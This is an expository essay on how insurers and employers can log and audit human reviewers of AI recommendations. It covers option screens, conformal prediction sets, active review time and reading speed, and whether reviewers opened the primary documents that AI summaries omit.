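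The insurer can measure the effort each option takes by telling several staff members what to decide on a test claim and timing them as they enter the decision. This is more accurate than counting clicks and words. Because the staff don't have to think about what to decide, the difference between the times is the extra work that the software imposes. If approving takes 3 seconds and asking for more evidence takes 4 minutes, a reviewer who asks for evidence in ten claims a day spends about 40 minutes doing so. The insurer should repeat the test whenever the screen changes and store the screen's version with each decision. Otherwise, an investigator may judge past approvals using timings from a different version of the screen.

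### Cases that no reviewer saw

A system can also narrow the choice before a reviewer opens anything. The Home Office says that a business rule in IPIC includes or excludes records based on set conditions, that managers can refine the results to suit operational demands, and that the tool returns them in order of priority. An official's decision to accept or reject gives no information about the people the rule left out, or about those so far down the list that nobody reached them. Being left out may help someone who would otherwise face enforcement but harm someone waiting for a favourable decision.

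Hiring has the same problem on a larger scale. ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* (ADM is automated decision-making) lists tools that score CVs, predict whether a candidate will succeed in the selection process and assess candidates through games or psychometric tests. Any of these could remove an applicant before a manager sees the application. The ICO's main evidence on their use, in *Recruitment rewired*, comes from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk to it, so it may not reflect the practices of employers who would rather not discuss their screening.

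Suppose a tool removes 800 of 1,000 applicants and a manager carefully reviews the other 200. The manager's override rate describes only those 200. To cover the rest, the employer needs a short entry for each removed applicant with the rule or score that removed them, the cut-off and the tool's version. The employer also needs to know whether anyone could have brought the applicant back.

These entries record who was removed, but not whether the removals were right. To check this, the organisation can mix a random sample of screened-out cases with ordinary cases and send them to experienced staff without saying which are which. Suppose an insurer's system closed 8,000 claims in a year without human review, and staff found that 6 of a random 300 should have stayed open. The best estimate would be 160 wrongly closed claims, with a plausible range of about 75 to 340. Even 75 would be a problem,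 and a log of reviewers' decisions would not reveal it.

### Experiments with several options

The evidence favours showing reviewers short lists of options that vary in length with the AI's uncertainty. Much of this evidence concerns prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that a model gives instead of a single answer. The simplest kind always contains the same number of answers, such as the model's top three. A conformal prediction set is longer when the model is less sure, and the method fixes in advance how often the set will miss the right answer.

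The insurer could build such sets from 99 past claims whose right outcomes it knows. For each claim, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the right outcome from 1. A high result means that the model thought the right outcome unlikely. The insurer then sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as a threshold, q. For a new claim, the set contains every outcome y for which

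1 − f(y) < q

where f(y) is the model's probability for that outcome. If q is 0.75, the set includes every outcome with a probability above 0.25. A model that gave refusal 0.55, more evidence 0.30, a specialist 0.10 and payment 0.05 would display refusal and more evidence. Sets built this way contain the right outcome at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new claims resemble the old ones.

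Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested both kinds of list in a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. All of them saw every possible label, 20 for the photographs and 10 for the other tasks. One group had no further help, another also saw the model's top three answers, and a third also saw a conformal set. The researchers made sure the two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

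| Task | Average length of conformal set | Stated chance that the list contains the right answer | Answers chosen from top-three list | Answers chosen from conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 1.82 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with top-three lists on all three tasks, by between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-three lists. People with top-three lists were also more accurate than people without help for emotions and names, but not reliably for objects. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed. People who used them were reliably faster only at classifying names, and for emotions the group without help was the fastest on average.

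A fixed list of three must include weak answers whenever the model has high confidence in one, which may partly explain why it helped less than conformal sets. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the advantage of conformal sets to their being shorter on average and varying in length to indicate uncertainty. In a follow-up on emotions, they used the same model but increased the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets helped most when they contained one answer. An insurer that required three alternatives on every screen might therefore make its reviewers less accurate, and a record showing only one displayed option doesn't alone prove that the screen was badly designed.

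Participants could have been accurate without exercising independent judgement, however. A set with one answer is simply a recommendation, and a participant who copied it without looking at the photograph would usually have been right. Participants could choose any label but rarely chose one outside the list. They may have agreed with the list, or they may have stopped considering other labels. They chose from the conformal sets about as often as the sets were stated to be right, but this does not show that they chose other labels when the sets were wrong.

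The model alone was also more accurate than people with its help on two of the three tasks. It got 67.2% of the emotions right, eight points more than people with conformal sets. On the photographs, people did better than the model even without help, but seeing its sets tended to make them less accurate on kinds of object that the model recognised poorly. The participants were members of the public who were told the right answer after every response, so they could learn how far to trust the lists. Claims reviewers seldom get such feedback.

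An auditor needs to know whether the reviewer could choose an outcome outside the list. Cresswell and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Straitouri and colleagues that would allow experts to choose only from the conformal set. Straitouri and colleagues first tested it on simulated experts, and later work with human participants compared people who had to stay within the set with people who did not. Under such a rule, a reviewer whose set omits the right outcome cannot choose it, however carefully she reads the file. The insurer would need to log the restriction with every decision, because an auditor would otherwise attribute the mistake to the reviewer.

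The promised coverage is also only an average. Like the AI's overall accuracy, it can be high even when the results on medical claims are poor, so the insurer should check coverage by type of claim.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is underdefined. If the set contains "refuse" and "ask for more evidence", and one of them is right, reviewer 14 still can't tell from the set which is more likely to be right, or by how much. With reliable probabilities, she could weigh the chance of a wrongful refusal against the harm of a delay. An auditor who sees that she chose one of the two can't conclude from the set alone that she used it badly.

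### Comparing one screen with another

An insurer will learn more about its own reviewers by comparing its own screens. It can borrow a method from recommender systems, the software that chooses which films or products to show a customer. A list of purchases does not show whether a customer disliked a film or never saw it listed, so a good recommender log includes the whole displayed list, even the items the customer ignored. If the system varies the list at random, the log also includes the probability of showing each item in each position.

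These probabilities allow the insurer to estimate what would have happened if every reviewer had used the same screen. Suppose it compares the present two-button screen with a new one that displays all four outcomes side by side. It wants to learn most about medical claims, so it shows the new screen for a random half of those and a random tenth of the routine ones. Experienced staff then decide all 1,000 claims again to establish the right outcomes:

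| | Routine claims | Medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of the four-option screen | 10% | 50% |
| Right decisions with two buttons | 684 of 720 | 45 of 100 |
| Right decisions with four options | 76 of 80 | 60 of 100 |

A simple count favours the old screen, with 88.9% of decisions right against 75.6%. But the new screen did no worse on routine claims and much better on medical ones. It only looks worse because it had more than its share of the difficult claims. The correction is to divide each right decision by the probability of the screen on which the reviewer made it:

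V = (1/n) × Σ (r / p)

V is the estimated accuracy if every claim had used a given screen, and n is the total number of claims, 1,000. The sum covers the claims that did use that screen. For each of these, r is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong, and p is the probability that the claim would get that screen. For the new screen, the 76 right routine decisions count as 760 and the 60 right medical ones as 120, so V is 88%. For the old screen, V is 85%.

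The estimate still has a margin of error. On medical claims, the new screen's advantage of 15 points could plausibly be anything from 1 to 29. Very small probabilities increase the error, because a single claim can then count as much as hundreds of others. The insurer also has to save each probability when it shows the screen, since it may not be able to calculate the probability later. If the same reviewers use both screens, they may look on the old one for options they remember from the new one. Assigning each reviewer to one screen for several weeks reduces this problem and avoids wrong clicks on buttons that keep moving, but it leaves fewer independent comparisons.

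The same method can measure the effects of order and defaults. An insurer should not preselect refusal on real claims for this purpose, but it can do so on seeded cases. If reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of valid test claims when nothing is preselected and 25% when "refuse" is, the default adds about 15 percentage points to the rate of wrongful refusals. The insurer cannot get this figure from its old records if every reviewer had the same default, because there are no decisions made without it for comparison.

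## Measuring the time spent on review

A screen with four clear options is little help if the reviewer approves the refusal before considering any of them. The insurer's log records the approval at 10:32, but not when reviewer 14 started on the claim.

### Why the gap between two timestamps misleads

The simplest estimate of review time is the gap between a reviewer's consecutive decisions, which can be calculated from times already in the log. If reviewer 14 decided one claim at 10:19 and the next at 10:32, the gap is 13 minutes. That is long enough to read the medical report, but the reviewer may have spent the time on other things. The estimate improves if the software also logs when the claim appeared on the screen. If the page was open for 70 seconds, most of the 13 minutes went on something else, and the reviewer may not have been looking at the claim for all 70 seconds either.

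Researchers who study online courses have the same problem, because course software records clicks rather than attention. In *Penetrating the Black Box of Time-on-task Estimation*, Kovanović, Gašević and colleagues (2015) used about 167,000 log records from 81 students to estimate the time spent on each activity in 15 different ways. Some methods used the raw gaps between events. Others capped long gaps at 10, 30 or 60 minutes, or replaced them with the student's average for that activity. Depending on the method, estimated time explained between 6% and 28% of the variation in final grades. Nobody had watched the students at work, so the researchers could not say which method was most accurate.

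The course software also logged some actions, such as writing a message, only when they ended, so nobody could separate the time spent writing from the time spent reading beforehand. A claims log can likewise mix reading time with data entry. On the screen described earlier, entering a request for more evidence takes four minutes and approving a refusal takes three seconds. If the insurer counts data entry as review, reviewers who approve refusals will look careless even if they read the file as closely as everyone else.

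### Counting the active seconds

To calculate active review time, which leaves out idle stretches, the software has to log six kinds of event: display (the page appears), focus (its window starts responding to the keyboard), blur (another window takes over), scroll, input (a click, keystroke or mouse movement) and decision. For reviewer 14, the log might contain these entries:

| Seconds since display | Event | Seconds until next event | Page in focus? |
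|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Display and focus | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | Scroll | 6 | Yes |
| 9 | Scroll | 25 | Yes |
| 34 | Blur | 29 | No |
| 63 | Focus | 7 | Yes |
| 70 | Decision: approve refusal | | |

The insurer adds up the gaps during which the page was in focus and shortens any gap that exceeds a stated idle limit:

A = Σ min(g, L)

A is the active review time, g is the length of each gap in focus, and L is the idle limit. With a limit of 60 seconds, no gap needs shortening, so A is 3 + 6 + 25 + 7 = 41 seconds. Time spent typing a justification or filling in a form should go into a separate total.

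The 25-second gap is the doubtful one. Reviewer 14 may have been reading the summary, which takes no clicks, or may have been looking out of the window. Some systems drop a long gap altogether instead of shortening it, which makes the choice of limit matter even more:

| Idle limit | Active time if long gaps are shortened | Active time if long gaps are dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 18 seconds | 3 seconds |
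| 15 seconds | 31 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 30 seconds or more | 41 seconds | 41 seconds |

Hospitals have used limits across and beyond this range. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies, 58 of which measured active use of the software. The limits in those 58 studies ranged from 5 seconds to 5 minutes, and 24 of them did not explain how they defined active use. Only eight of the 102 studies reported checking a measure against another source. Seventeen warned that such measures may undercount time, for example when people read without clicking.

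Long limits, by contrast, can overstate review time. If reviewer 14 had taken a four-minute private call with the claim still in focus, a five-minute limit would have counted the whole call as review, while a 60-second limit would have counted only one minute of it.

A sensible limit is the time that a slow reader needs for one screenful of text. That is about a minute for the 180-word summary and more than two minutes for a 400-word page of the medical report. *Time-on-Task Estimation by data-driven Outlier Detection based on Learning Activities* (Rotelli and Monreale, 2022) also treats each activity separately, because typical durations differ so much. The insurer can check its limits by watching a few dozen reviews, with the reviewers' consent, and noting when they turn to something else. Kovanović and colleagues describe an earlier study of tutoring software that used such observations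 and found that 80 seconds was the best cut-off for spotting students who had stopped working.

The insurer should set the limit before it investigates anyone. It should also keep the raw events so that others can repeat the calculation with a different limit. An investigator should use the most generous count, here the full 70 seconds, to argue that a review was too short, and a strict count to argue that it was long enough.

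Window focus is also an imperfect guide, because a reviewer with two monitors can read the summary on one while typing in a window on the other. The software should log whether the page stayed visible after it lost focus, and which window gained focus. If that window held the medical report, the 29 seconds count as review time.

### What reading speed can rule out

The 41 seconds mean more when compared with the amount of text. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. Dividing the number of words by the speed gives the time for one full reading:

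| Text | At 175 words a minute | At 238 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary (180 words) | 62 seconds | 45 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Medical report (1,900 words) | 10 min 51 s | 7 min 59 s | 6 min 20 s |

Forty-one seconds is slightly less than the average reader needs for the 180-word summary, but it does not show that reviewer 14 skipped any of it. The required speed is about 263 words a minute, which is well within the normal range. With an idle limit of 5 seconds and the long gaps shortened, active time would fall to 18 seconds and the required speed would rise to 600 words a minute. Because of that software setting, an investigator might have accused reviewer 14 of approving the summary without reading it.

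The result for the medical report is much firmer. Reading 1,900 words in 41 seconds would require a speed of about 2,800 words a minute, and even reading them in the full 70 seconds would require more than 1,600. According to a review of speed reading cited by Brysbaert, rates above 1,000 words a minute are impossible without a severe loss of understanding. Reviewer 14 therefore did not read the whole report during this visit to the page, whatever the idle limit.

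A reviewer who spends too little time to read the whole report may still have read the part that mattered, since searching for a word such as "sit" could turn up the doctor's finding in a few seconds. Long times are even weaker evidence. If the page was active for nine minutes, the reviewer could have read the report, reread one paragraph several times, or scrolled occasionally while thinking about something else. Some reviewers may also wait until enough time has passed if they know that the insurer has set a minimum.

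The average reading speed for the general population may not fit a particular reviewer. Older people and people reading in a second language tend to read more slowly, and long words slow everyone down, so a medical report probably takes longer to read than ordinary non-fiction of the same length. Someone who knows the standard parts of a form can skip them. The insurer should assume a fast reading speed when deciding whether the recorded time was too short for a reviewer to have read a document, and should never treat the average as a minimum that each reviewer has to meet.

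### Work that the page does not capture

If a reviewer opens ten claims in separate tabs at nine o'clock and finishes the last at ten, adding up the time each page was open could give nearly ten hours of review for that one hour. Focus events largely prevent this, since normally only one window has focus at a time. Each event needs both the claim's number and the reviewer's, or the software may assign time spent on one claim to another.

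Interruptions spread one review over several visits. Reviewer 14 might have studied the file for twelve minutes on Monday, waited for a colleague's answer and come back on Tuesday at 10:31 to enter the decision. The 70 seconds would then be only the end of a careful review. The insurer should add up all of a reviewer's visits to a claim before the decision and keep the individual visits in the record. It can't always rely on how the software defines a session. *Metrics for Outpatient Portal Use Based on Log File Analysis*, which examined the logs of a website for patients, found single sessions that apparently lasted for days and corrected them by limiting the gap between actions.

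Reviewers need to enter the time they spend on phone calls and paper files themselves. A call to the claimant's doctor may be the most useful part of a review, but the screen activity looks the same as during a private call. The insurer could provide a button for "working on this claim away from the screen" and store that time in a separate field, because the reviewer reported it and the software did not measure it. The phone system's log can confirm the time of a call and the phone number. If part of the file exists only on paper, a short time on the screen does not prove that it went unread.

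### One click for many claims

In a batch approval, a reviewer decides several claims with a single action. The insurer can divide the active time by the number of claims, but an average of 12 seconds over 50 claims could mean that the reviewer spent ten minutes on one and no time on the other 49. Each claim's record therefore needs the batch size and the time, if any, that the reviewer spent on that claim alone before approving the batch.

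The best-known example is PXDX, a system used by the large American health insurer Cigna, which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023. An algorithm flagged tests and treatments that a company list did not match to the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. One former doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Company documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months, with doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

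ProPublica does not explain how Cigna arrived at the 1.2 seconds, which could be active time, time with a page open or batch time divided by the number of claims. But the number of refusals allows a rough check. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had spent eight hours a day for 40 days on nothing else, each claim would have received less than 10 seconds on average. An auditor can make the same calculation from any log that contains names and dates, even if it has no focus events.

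Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. When the reporters asked whether the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" but did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. Two Cigna members later sued, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, alleging that the company had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly, as California's insurance rules require.

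PXDX matched codes against a list and was more than a decade old at the time, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to a modern AI's arguments. The 1.2 seconds also reflect the process more than any individual doctor, as the doctors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared their cases. In a later article, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, ProPublica reported that Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Some of the company's doctors objected that they could not review these requests well in that time. The insurer should therefore log any time target next to the time taken.

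### When work arrives faster than people can review it

At average reading speed, reviewer 14 would need nearly six hours to read just the summary and the medical report in forty claims like this one. AI can lengthen review queues because it produces work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using 196,212 pull requests from a software company whose chief technology officer had asked staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

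By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

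The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they point out that many defects never lead to a reversal. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

They found that pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This time is the gap between two timestamps, so it includes nights, meetings and any wait for the author's reply, and a longer gap doesn't necessarily mean closer scrutiny. The AI-written pull requests also received about 9% more human comments, which is better evidence that reviewers engaged with them.

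Studies of publicly available code find a similar strain, but they too measure whether a review took place rather than how long it took. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that develop AI and finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show such signs, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review.

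Hospitals have measured much shorter reviews. In *Alert dwell time*, McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015) proposed measuring dwell time, which is how long an alert that interrupts a doctor's prescribing stays on the screen before the doctor deals with it. They wanted to improve the alerts and prevent alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many alerts that they stop paying attention. A very short dwell time may therefore be due to a useless alert rather than a careless doctor. Dwell time is also longer for alerts that take several clicks to close.

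Dwell time is more informative when combined with what the doctor did next. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that did not interrupt the doctor's work. Doctors went straight from the alert to the patient's record in 33.8% of cases. The remaining alerts stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds. Doctors may have ignored them, but many alerts only passed on information, and 15 seconds may have been enough to read them.

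Time pressure can also change which way of presenting advice works best. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing people the AI's advice from the start with showing it only after they had given a first answer. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice from the start were significantly faster. Pressure also slightly increased overreliance on advice that came after a first answer, though according to the paper this probably depended on how rushed people were at each stage.

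Reviews will probably take longer if an insurer asks reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's recommendation, so the insurer should not compare their times with those from a screen that shows the recommendation immediately. A tight time target would also give managers a reason to stop asking for the first answer, which is the only record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the recommendation.

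### Fast experts

An experienced reviewer may need far less time than a novice, so flagging every review under five minutes would penalise skilled reviewers. The insurer can avoid this by comparing the time spent on each review with the same person's times on similar claims. This also accounts for differences in reading speed. For reviewer 14, similar claims would be medical claims with files of about the same length and the same recommended outcome.

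If her median for the last 60 such claims is nine minutes, 41 seconds is unusual, and an investigator should look for an earlier visit, a deadline or an interruption. If her median is 45 seconds, the 10:32 review was typical in length, and the insurer should ask how she handles medical claims in general and how much time it gives her for them. The median is a better guide than the mean because a few very long reviews can raise the mean a lot.

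Changes in review time during a shift can help to separate expertise from fatigue, because expertise changes little within a day. If a reviewer spends a median of eight minutes on medical claims before 11 a.m. and two minutes after 4 p.m., tiredness or a growing queue is a more likely reason than expertise, unless the office saves its easiest claims for the afternoon. Assigning claims to hours at random would rule out that last explanation. A decline over several months is harder to interpret, because reviewers get faster with practice but may also come to trust the AI more.

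An insurer can use test claims with known answers to check whether fast review does any harm. If reviewers catch as many wrong recommendations in their fast reviews as in their slow ones, on test claims of equal difficulty, the insurer has little reason to slow them down. An expert who knows where a medical report deals with sitting may need only twenty seconds to check it, but she still has to open the report.

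## Recording whether the reviewer consulted primary evidence

The log of open windows accounts for 9 of the 29 seconds that reviewer 14 spent away from the claim page. The application form was on her screen for those 9 seconds. She opened none of the other five documents in the file, including the medical report. A fast reader gets through about 45 words in 9 seconds, so she may have checked a name or a date. Whether that amounts to consulting the evidence depends on what counts as evidence for this decision and how much an "open" event can prove.

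### What counts as primary evidence

What counts as primary evidence depends on the decision and on what the reviewer is trained to assess. A radiologist deciding whether a scan shows a tumour needs the scan, not just a report on it. A lender needs the loan application, not just the score a model computed from it. Reviewer 14 has to decide whether the claimant can work at a desk. She has no training in reading spinal scans, so the best source she can assess is the report by the doctor who examined the claimant. That report is primary evidence for her, although a radiologist might treat it as second-hand.

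Quoted passages and translations are harder to classify. A passage the AI quotes word for word is original text, but the AI chose where it starts and stops, so the insurer should log it as "excerpt shown", not "document opened". A translation may be the only version of a letter the reviewer can read. It can substitute for the original if the record identifies the person or tool that translated it and the original stays in the file.

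A useful test is which document would settle a dispute over whether the summary was wrong. The insurer should answer this for each type of claim before any complaint arrives, because an investigator who already knows about the doctor's finding can easily say that the medical report was the one that mattered.

### Five levels of access

A field that says "evidence consulted: yes" merges several facts that need different proof. The insurer can separate five levels for each document:

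| Level | Event that supports it | Where the inference breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Existed | A stored version was in the file before the decision | The scanned pages may be blank or belong to another claimant |
| Reachable | The screen showed a working link, and the reviewer had permission to use it | The link may have been behind a menu or led to another system's login page |
| Opened | The reviewer clicked, and a page appeared | The software may have loaded the document by itself |
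| Inspected | The log lists the pages that appeared and the seconds each was in focus | The reviewer may have looked away, or read a printed copy |
| Used in the stated reason | The reviewer's reason contains a detail from the document | The detail may come from the AI's summary or from an earlier claim |

Reviewer 14's screen had links to all six documents, including the medical report, which she did not open. Only the first of the application form's four pages reached the fourth level.

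Mentioning a document does not give the reviewer access to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people question AI answers, uses the term "verification signifier" for language that suggests authority without exposing the source, such as "according to the agency's official notice". In an insurance claim, the equivalent would be "the medical evidence indicates fitness for desk work". The record should distinguish such phrases from references that name a document and link to the page.

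Prefetching makes reviewers look more diligent than they are. Many programs load documents in advance so that they open faster, and the server may then log six downloads within a second of the claim appearing. An auditor could conclude that reviewer 14 opened the whole file. The insurer should instead log when each page appears on the reviewer's screen and the click or keystroke that caused it. Thumbnails cause a similar error because they display the first page of every document at a size nobody can read. Logging the size at which each page appeared lets auditors distinguish thumbnails from readable pages.

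The log can miss reading done on paper. If a reviewer prints the medical report and reads it at her desk, the log contains a print command and no reading time. The entry for inspection should then be "unknown" rather than "no", because the log can't show whether she read the report. A reviewer may also know the report from the same person's earlier claim. The software can check whether she has opened the same version before. If it finds no record of this, and the reason she gave for her decision quotes the report, someone should ask her how she knew what it said.

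The fifth level needs a detail that the reviewer could not have taken from the summary. *Is That Clear?* (2026) shows one way to look for such details. Its experiment produced 540 observations of people reviewing AI responses, and in 360 of them the response broke a constraint it should have met. The researchers logged review time and how often participants opened a source, checked whether their written requests for changes described the planted problem, and asked afterwards whether they had noticed it. The insurer can similarly compare a reviewer's reason with both the summary and the documents. The reviewer could have taken "Fit for desk work" straight from the summary, but not "Cannot sit for more than half an hour, but her job allows her to stand." Even then, a reviewer may cite a document that did not influence her, or fail to mention one that did.

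### How reliable access logs are

Hospitals have the most experience with such logs, because since 2005 US rules have required healthcare organisations to record activity in systems that hold patient data. The logs were originally meant to show who looked at which patient's record, which is easier to establish than what they read there. Rule, Chiang and Hribar, in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*, reviewed 85 studies that used the logs for wider purposes. Only 19 of the studies checked their log-based measures against another source, and only 9 did so by watching people work.

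The checks gave mixed results. One study had originally assigned 5.9% of logged actions to the wrong activity. In another, the appointment lengths in the log were within 4% of those recorded by observers, but a third study's log overstated the time spent in the record per visit by 43%. Seven of the 85 studies reported that their logs were too coarse or too detailed to interpret. Some logs identified the patient's record but not the note or test result that the user had viewed. An insurer that logs only "file opened" has the same problem, because the entry doesn't show whether the reviewer opened the application form or the medical report.

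Software vendors increasingly supply ready-made measures, and 40 of the 102 later studies in Rule and colleagues' 2022 update used them. An insurer that buys a figure for "documents viewed" should ask what the vendor counts as a view. For example, *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, a hospital study, counted views within 12 hours after a doctor signed the note. It excluded views by doctors on the patient's primary team, assuming those views were part of writing the note. Both rules are reasonable, but different rules would have given the same notes a different number of readers.

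Low counts of opened records also need careful interpretation. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* (Chen, Hribar and colleagues, 2021) examined the logs of 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic. The ophthalmologists opened a median of one earlier note per visit, and on average 2.6% of the notes available. In 51.6% of visits, they opened no note from an earlier appointment at the clinic. The researchers say that this does not imply poor care. Doctors could also get information from summary views and separate imaging systems, neither of which the logs fully recorded, and from notes that their assistants had begun. Of all the notes opened, 38.9% were opened only by assistants and 20.1% only by the ophthalmologist.

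An insurer with claims assistants should also log what each assistant reads, under that assistant's name. If an assistant read the medical report and told reviewer 14 about the limit on sitting, the department had consulted the report even though reviewer 14 had not. But if the assistant left out the limit, reviewer 14 was relying on two incomplete summaries.

### What the AI left out

A reviewer who checks only the documents that the AI cites will not find out what it omitted. The insurer can detect the gap by comparing the documents in the file with those the AI read, those it cited and those the reviewer opened. Experienced staff give each document a weight for its relevance to this type of claim:

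| Document | Weight | AI read | AI cited | Reviewer opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 seconds |
| Policy | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Medical report | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Employer's statement | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Job description | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Earlier letters | 1 | Yes | No | No |

Coverage is the total weight of the documents in one of these groups divided by the total weight of the file:

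coverage = Σ w(group) / Σ w(file)

The AI read everything, so its coverage is 12 out of 12 (100%). The documents it cited cover 5 out of 12 (42%), and those reviewer 14 read cover 1 out of 12 (8%). Without weights, her coverage would be 17%, because the application form would count as much as the medical report. If she had opened every document the AI cited, her coverage would have risen to 42%, but she still would not have known about the doctor's finding.

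AI summaries often omit information. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations (statements the record does not support). It also cites an evaluation of emergency department summaries by the older GPT-4, where the gap was much smaller, with omissions in 47% of summaries and hallucinations in 42%. *ARC* (2025) measured how many of a document's main arguments appear in AI summaries. Every model it tested left some out, and legal opinions were harder for the models than the other material.

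Omissions are also hard to spot because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out, the summary has no passage to inspect. Software has to start from the source and work out what the summary should have included. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would have covered in a summary. For each new AI summary, the model picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in it, and a language model checks which of them the summary fails to cover. In a test on 25 admissions, two clinicians looked at the ten highest-ranked omissions for each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 when a language model had judged the sentences' importance. Almost half of the flags were therefore false alarms in the clinicians' judgement, but ten sentences take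 much less time to check than a whole file.

The insurer could train a similar model on decision letters that its staff wrote before they had AI summaries. Using more recent behaviour would be riskier. Lin and colleagues mention earlier work that treated the notes a clinician opened as evidence of which notes were worth reading. If claims reviewers skip medical reports because the summaries don't mention them, weights learned from their clicks will be low for those reports, and coverage will look good even though the reviewers neglected them.

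"AI read" also needs a definition. An agent's log may show that it opened the medical report even if the software passed only the first few pages to the model, so the record should state which pages the model received. Even then, those pages may not have influenced the summary. Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary depends on a particular fact in the source. The insurer could try something similar by changing "half an hour" to "all day" in a copy of the report and running the agent several times on each version. If the summaries don't differ, the finding probably had no effect. But summaries can also change when a fact is only reworded. After the researchers adjusted for this, their method's AUC was only 0.59 to 0.62, not far above guessing, so the test is better suited to generating questions than to proving an omission.

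### How often people open the sources

Studies of ordinary readers suggest that few people open a source when the text seems to answer their question. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center study that tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study was observational, so it cannot show that the summaries caused the difference.

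The 1% is also an inference. The researchers counted a click when the next page a person visited matched one of the first three sources in the summary, so they would have missed sources further down the list or opened later. They collected the search pages again in April, and the sources may have changed by then. On a phone, the summary may have displayed no sources until the person tapped "Show more", so some people may not have clicked because the evidence was hard to reach.

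Wikipedia readers open cited sources even less often. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded how readers of the English edition used its references for four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of views of pages with linked references (0.56% on computers and 0.13% on mobile devices). They held the cursor over a footnote long enough to see its details in 1.4% of views. Nobody clicked on 93% of the 24 million links during those weeks.

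The same behaviour can look quite different when it is reported as a total. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a later review, reports that Wikipedia's references received more than 14 million clicks in a month. A claims department could announce that its reviewers had opened 20,000 documents, but that figure is hard to interpret without the number of claims and the number of documents in each file.

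Wikipedia readers clicked on references more often on short and low-quality pages. Piccardi and colleagues take this to mean that people turn to references when the article lacks what they are looking for. If claims reviewers behave similarly, a summary that seems complete will discourage them from opening the file, even if the summary is incomplete.

Most people who search Google or read Wikipedia have no duty to check anything, so these percentages are poor estimates of what a claims reviewer does. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) came somewhat closer to a review task by asking 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without telling them to look at the references. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%, yet their satisfaction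 remained high. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers note that cursor movements do not fully measure attention.

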